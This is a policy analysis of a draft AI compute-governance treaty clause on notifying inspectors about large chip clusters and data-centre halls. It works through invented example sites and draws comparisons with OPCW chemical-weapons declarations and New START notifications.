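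The draft clause classifies the 40 MW mine correctly only because the treaty's annex gives its new ASICs a score of zero. If a manufacturer launched a model before the technical body listed it, owners would have to use the default score for unknown chips, 3.5 H100-equivalents per kilowatt. A 3.5 kW mining machine would then count as about 12 H100-equivalents. Two machines would cross the low threshold, 164 would cross the high one, and the mine's whole order would count as about 135,000 H100-equivalents. Every mine that bought the new model would trigger a false alarm. The technical body could prevent this by granting a provisional score of zero as soon as the manufacturer certifies that the chip has no multiply-accumulate circuits.

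The second mine has one feature, water cooling, and the clause requires two. A small generator that runs only the pumps does not count as a second, because it can't keep the computers running. If the owner raised the backup supply for the computers from zero to 2 MW, the building would have two features and both versions would require a notice. The notice would be a false alarm if the owner kept mining, but few miners would pay for such a generator. The owner might argue that the building has no power available for AI while ASICs are using all of it. But an operator can unplug ASICs in days, so paragraph 1(c) refers to what a hall is able to supply.

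The AI building at the 50 MW mine is air-cooled and has no backup power. Its fast network is the only feature that counts toward the hall trigger, so the trigger does not apply. The low-threshold version requires notice of the 1,600 H100s by 25 January, and an operator that files that day can receive them from 26 March. The high-threshold version requires no notice because 1,600 is below its threshold of 2,000. It would require notice if the operator ordered 2,008 H100s, or 251 servers instead of 200. The other nine buildings do not change the result under either version. Under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft, the 1,600 chips could still complete a prohibited training run in 7.3 days. Requiring no notice is therefore right for an agreement about thousands of chips, but it would be a serious failure in an agreement meant to stop such runs.

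The refresh raises the 4.2 MW hall's capacity from 3,000 to about 14,900 H100-equivalents without changing its power draw. The notice is due long before most deliveries would begin, and the chips can arrive 14 days after filing because inspectors already know the hall. If the operator bought only 141 Rubins and removed the H100s that used the same power, the net increase would be just under 1,000 H100-equivalents. Under the high-threshold version, that change would go in the 90-day report. The low-threshold version would allow only two Rubins on the same terms.

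The clause wrongly requires notification of the new tenant at the 10 MW hall. The tenant had no declared power before, so its agreement exceeds the 500 kW limit, but the hall can do exactly what it did in May. Inspectors need only the new tenant's name. The chemical-weapons rules are more sensible, since a new owner or operating company does not need the usual five days' notice and can wait until the next regular declaration, according to the 2022 revision of OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013).

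Paragraph 1(d) should therefore end with the words "unless the tenant takes over declared chips in a declared hall and adds none". With that exception, the change moves to the 90-day report. If the tenant brought 114 Rubins of its own, about 1,008 H100-equivalents, the high-threshold version would again require advance notice. Under the exception, inspectors may not know the tenant's name for up to three months, but that is tolerable because the same operator still controls access to the site.

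The empty factory shell could hold 4,800 Rubins, or about 42,400 H100-equivalents, so requiring notice is correct even if the owner has no tenant and has ordered no chips. If the shell had 400 kW instead of 12 MW, it would fall below the power limit and need no notice, though it could still hold 160 Rubins, or about 1,400 H100-equivalents. That result is correct under the high-threshold version but wrong under the low-threshold version, because the shell could hold 88 times the site threshold.

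### Which errors to accept

That miss would give inspectors less warning, but they would still receive a notice. When the owner of the 400 kW hall orders enough chips to cross the low threshold, the chip trigger applies. It gives inspectors at least 60 days' notice if the site will have 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, and at least 14 days' notice if it will have fewer. If the 12 MW hall is finished on 1 December, its notice on 15 March gives them more than eight months. After a false alarm, the operator has to file a form and the authority has to read it, but there is little other work unless the authority sends inspectors to every site that files.

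Lowering the power limit in the low-threshold version would not help much. At 100 kW, a hall could still hold 40 Rubins, or about 350 H100-equivalents, 22 times the site threshold. The lower limit would also affect many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kW worldwide, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, and these figures leave out unlabelled server rooms. The low-threshold version should keep the 500 kW limit and rely on the chip trigger below it.

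Six invented sites can expose bad wording, but they can't show how often each error would happen. The operators in these examples are also all honest. An owner who wanted to avoid a notice would probably look for weaknesses in the phrase "could have them within 90 days", because it depends on a forecast.

### How many notices to expect

By a rough count, the high-threshold version would produce 1,800 notices a year, or about seven each working day. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million leading AI chips exist, which would fill about 2,000 sites at an average of 10,000 per site. If each site files for new chips every two years and for a large tenant every four, that makes 1,500 notices a year. New halls and conversions would add another 300. Ordinary cloud data centres with two of the listed features would also add a one-off batch of notices, possibly several thousand, when the treaty begins.

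The number of filings under the low-threshold version depends on how many small clusters exist, which nobody knows. If a million of the chips, about 5%, are in clusters averaging 40 chips, there are 25,000 such clusters. If each filed one notice a year, there would be 100 notices every working day, plus 100,000 quarterly reports a year. Each of these assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the two versions would still differ greatly in the number of filings.

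The New START arms control treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, required both sides to report changes to their missiles, launchers and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 19,852 notifications and 328 inspections since February 2011. That is more than 2,000 notifications a year and about 60 for each inspection. The two governments thus handled roughly the volume expected under the high-threshold version. But they were reporting on their own armed forces' equipment, whereas an AI treaty would depend on thousands of private companies. The low-threshold version would need national authorities to read most notices and send the technical body only the larger or more unusual ones.

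### Late and missing notices

The chemical-weapons treaty is a better guide to punctuality because its declarations also begin with private companies. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 90 states with something to declare had reported their 2024 activities by the end of March 2026, and 21 of them had missed the deadline a year earlier. Some were one day late, and Kuwait was almost a year late. States did better with forecasts for 2026 at industrial plants, where only two of 37 were late, neither by more than four days. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of forecasts, because the 37 include most of the big chemical producers, which have well-established national authorities.

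The OPCW says in its handbook that states often fail to report additional activities on time, and that many become known only through the next annual declaration or an inspection. States have also discovered plants that had operated undeclared for years. Late and missing notices are likely under an AI treaty too, so each site notice should be compared with the supplier's notice of the chip transfer.

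The OPCW similarly compares one state's chemical export figures with another's import figures. These often don't match because states define imports differently, shipments leave in one year and arrive in the next, or someone makes a clerical error. AI chips should be easier to match, because inspectors can compare serial numbers instead of yearly totals.

When a chemical plant shrinks below the declaration threshold and its state sends nothing, the OPCW cannot tell whether activity has fallen or the state forgot to file. It encourages states to list such plants anyway. The AI clause should make listing compulsory for sites that fall below its own threshold, with a one-line report every 90 days until a site leaves the register.

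### Protecting trade secrets

A notice can reveal a company's plans before its competitors could learn of them elsewhere. The 50 MW mine would have to disclose in January that it had ordered 1,600 H100s, at least two months before they arrived. If the notice leaked, a rival could learn how much computing the company was about to offer, or a supplier could learn how badly it needed the chips.

Chemical producers face a similar risk, and the OPCW limits it partly by letting states declare the output of Schedule 3 plants in ranges. An AI treaty could also use ranges in the copies of notices that other governments receive. Those governments might see that a site will have between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, while the national authority and the technical body see the exact figure. However, the treaty should not use ranges to decide when a notice is due. A state reports an upward change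 at a Schedule 3 plant when output moves into a higher range. Under that rule, an AI operator could grow from 1,000 to 9,999 H100-equivalents without reporting anything.

From its first day, the technical body would also need a secure way to receive notices. The OPCW introduced its system for sending classified declarations electronically in 2014, 17 years after the Convention entered into force. Paper and hand delivery may be adequate for an annual declaration, but they would use up much of a 14-day notice period.

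### Rulings for operators in doubt

An operator unsure whether a generator counts as backup power should be able to ask a national authority before buying it. Slow answers would defeat the purpose, as the year-long average wait at the EPA showed, so the authority could have 30 days to answer. If the question contained everything a notice requires, its date could also count as the filing date. The operator would then lose no time by asking, and if no answer came, the question would become the notice.

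National authorities may rule differently on the same equipment, and operators would soon learn which authority was the most lenient. The technical body should publish each ruling without the company's name and have the power to overrule it for future cases.

Inspectors will also have questions for operators. When the OPCW asks a state to clarify a declaration, it urges the state to send an initial reply within 90 days. If the missing information prevents the OPCW from determining whether it may inspect a plant, it sends a reminder after 60 days and tells the Executive Council if 90 days pass without a reply. Those periods suit annual declarations, but under the AI clause's 60-day wait, the chips could arrive a month before the answer. The wait should stop on the day inspectors ask a necessary question and restart when the operator answers it.

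### Disputes between governments

A ruling settles a company's question, but another government may reject it. New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for such disputes, one of which closely resembles the problem of AI halls that return to mining. The United States had converted some submarine missile launchers and B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty. In February 2018, the Arms Control Association reports, Russia objected to the conversion methods. It said it could not confirm that the launchers were incapable of returning to nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* explains that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible and that the commission was still discussing the matter months later.

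The AI clause would lead to the same argument if it said only that a hall must no longer be "suitable for AI". Both sides can check the 90-day restart test, although they may still disagree about cases near the limit.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission was useful for settling technical details. A year after the treaty took effect, the commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set procedures for demonstrating the equipment that played back missile-test data. Its sixth agreement changed a paragraph of the treaty's protocol. Negotiators of an AI treaty could give a similar body the power to clarify terms such as "fast internal network" without reopening the whole text.

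But a consultation procedure works only while both sides take part. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that Russia stopped sending notifications the day it announced its suspension of the treaty in February 2023, and soon rejected an American request for an emergency session. The United States withheld its own notifications from June. Without the regular data, it no longer had a treaty baseline for judging the number of Russian warheads. It remained highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024, but could not rule out a small excess.

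An AI treaty would probably fail in the same uneven way. If notices stopped, governments could still find many of the largest data centres by satellite and from public records, but they would lose track of moderate growth and small conversions. The high-threshold agreement would therefore keep more of its value than the low-threshold one. To limit the damage, the clause should state that a notice remains due during a dispute and that inspectors can visit without waiting for a meeting of the parties.

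### Keeping the numbers up to date

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold draws a sharp line, and recommends thresholds that regulators can readily update. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests convening a panel of experts regularly and giving regulators the power to act quickly. It cites the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission can change the computing threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament.

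The European experience shows that regulators may not use a power to update a threshold. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure that dates from 2023. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026, although dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

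Members of the chemical-weapons treaty defined "additionally planned activities" in May 1997, within weeks of the treaty taking effect. But they took until 2000 to agree how dilute a mixture of most Schedule 2 and all Schedule 3 chemicals had to be before it was exempt from declaration, and until 2009 to agree the limits for the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals. If an AI treaty took 12 years to settle a threshold, the number would be based on chips that hardly anyone still owned.

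The emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft are much faster, but last only 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could block approval. An emergency threshold could therefore expire before the end of a 60-day wait it had triggered. The clause should say that a notice filed under a temporary threshold remains valid after the threshold expires, and that the full wait still applies.

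Some numbers need no vote at all. The power limit depends on the site threshold and the efficiency of the best chip on sale:

power limit = site threshold / H100-equivalents per kilowatt

For the high-threshold version, 2,000 / 3.5 gives about 570 kW, which the clause rounds down to 500. If the next generation of chips were twice as efficient, the formula would give about 285 kW. The technical body could publish the new figure every January, and it would take effect in April unless the Council voted to stop it, so a delay by the Council would not keep the old figure in force. Operators with projects under way could finish them under the previous limit if they reported the hall in their next 90-day report or, if the site was unregistered, in a one-off declaration.

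The site threshold is different because it depends on how much computing is dangerous. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, while companies just above it will press governments to raise it, as France and Germany did in Europe. The Council should have to vote on the threshold every year, on the advice of a published expert review, even if it leaves the number unchanged. Companies could also have a right of rebuttal, but only after filing a notice. An operator that showed its hall was for ordinary cloud computing could be spared further inspections, but the notice would stay on record in case the hall's use changed again.
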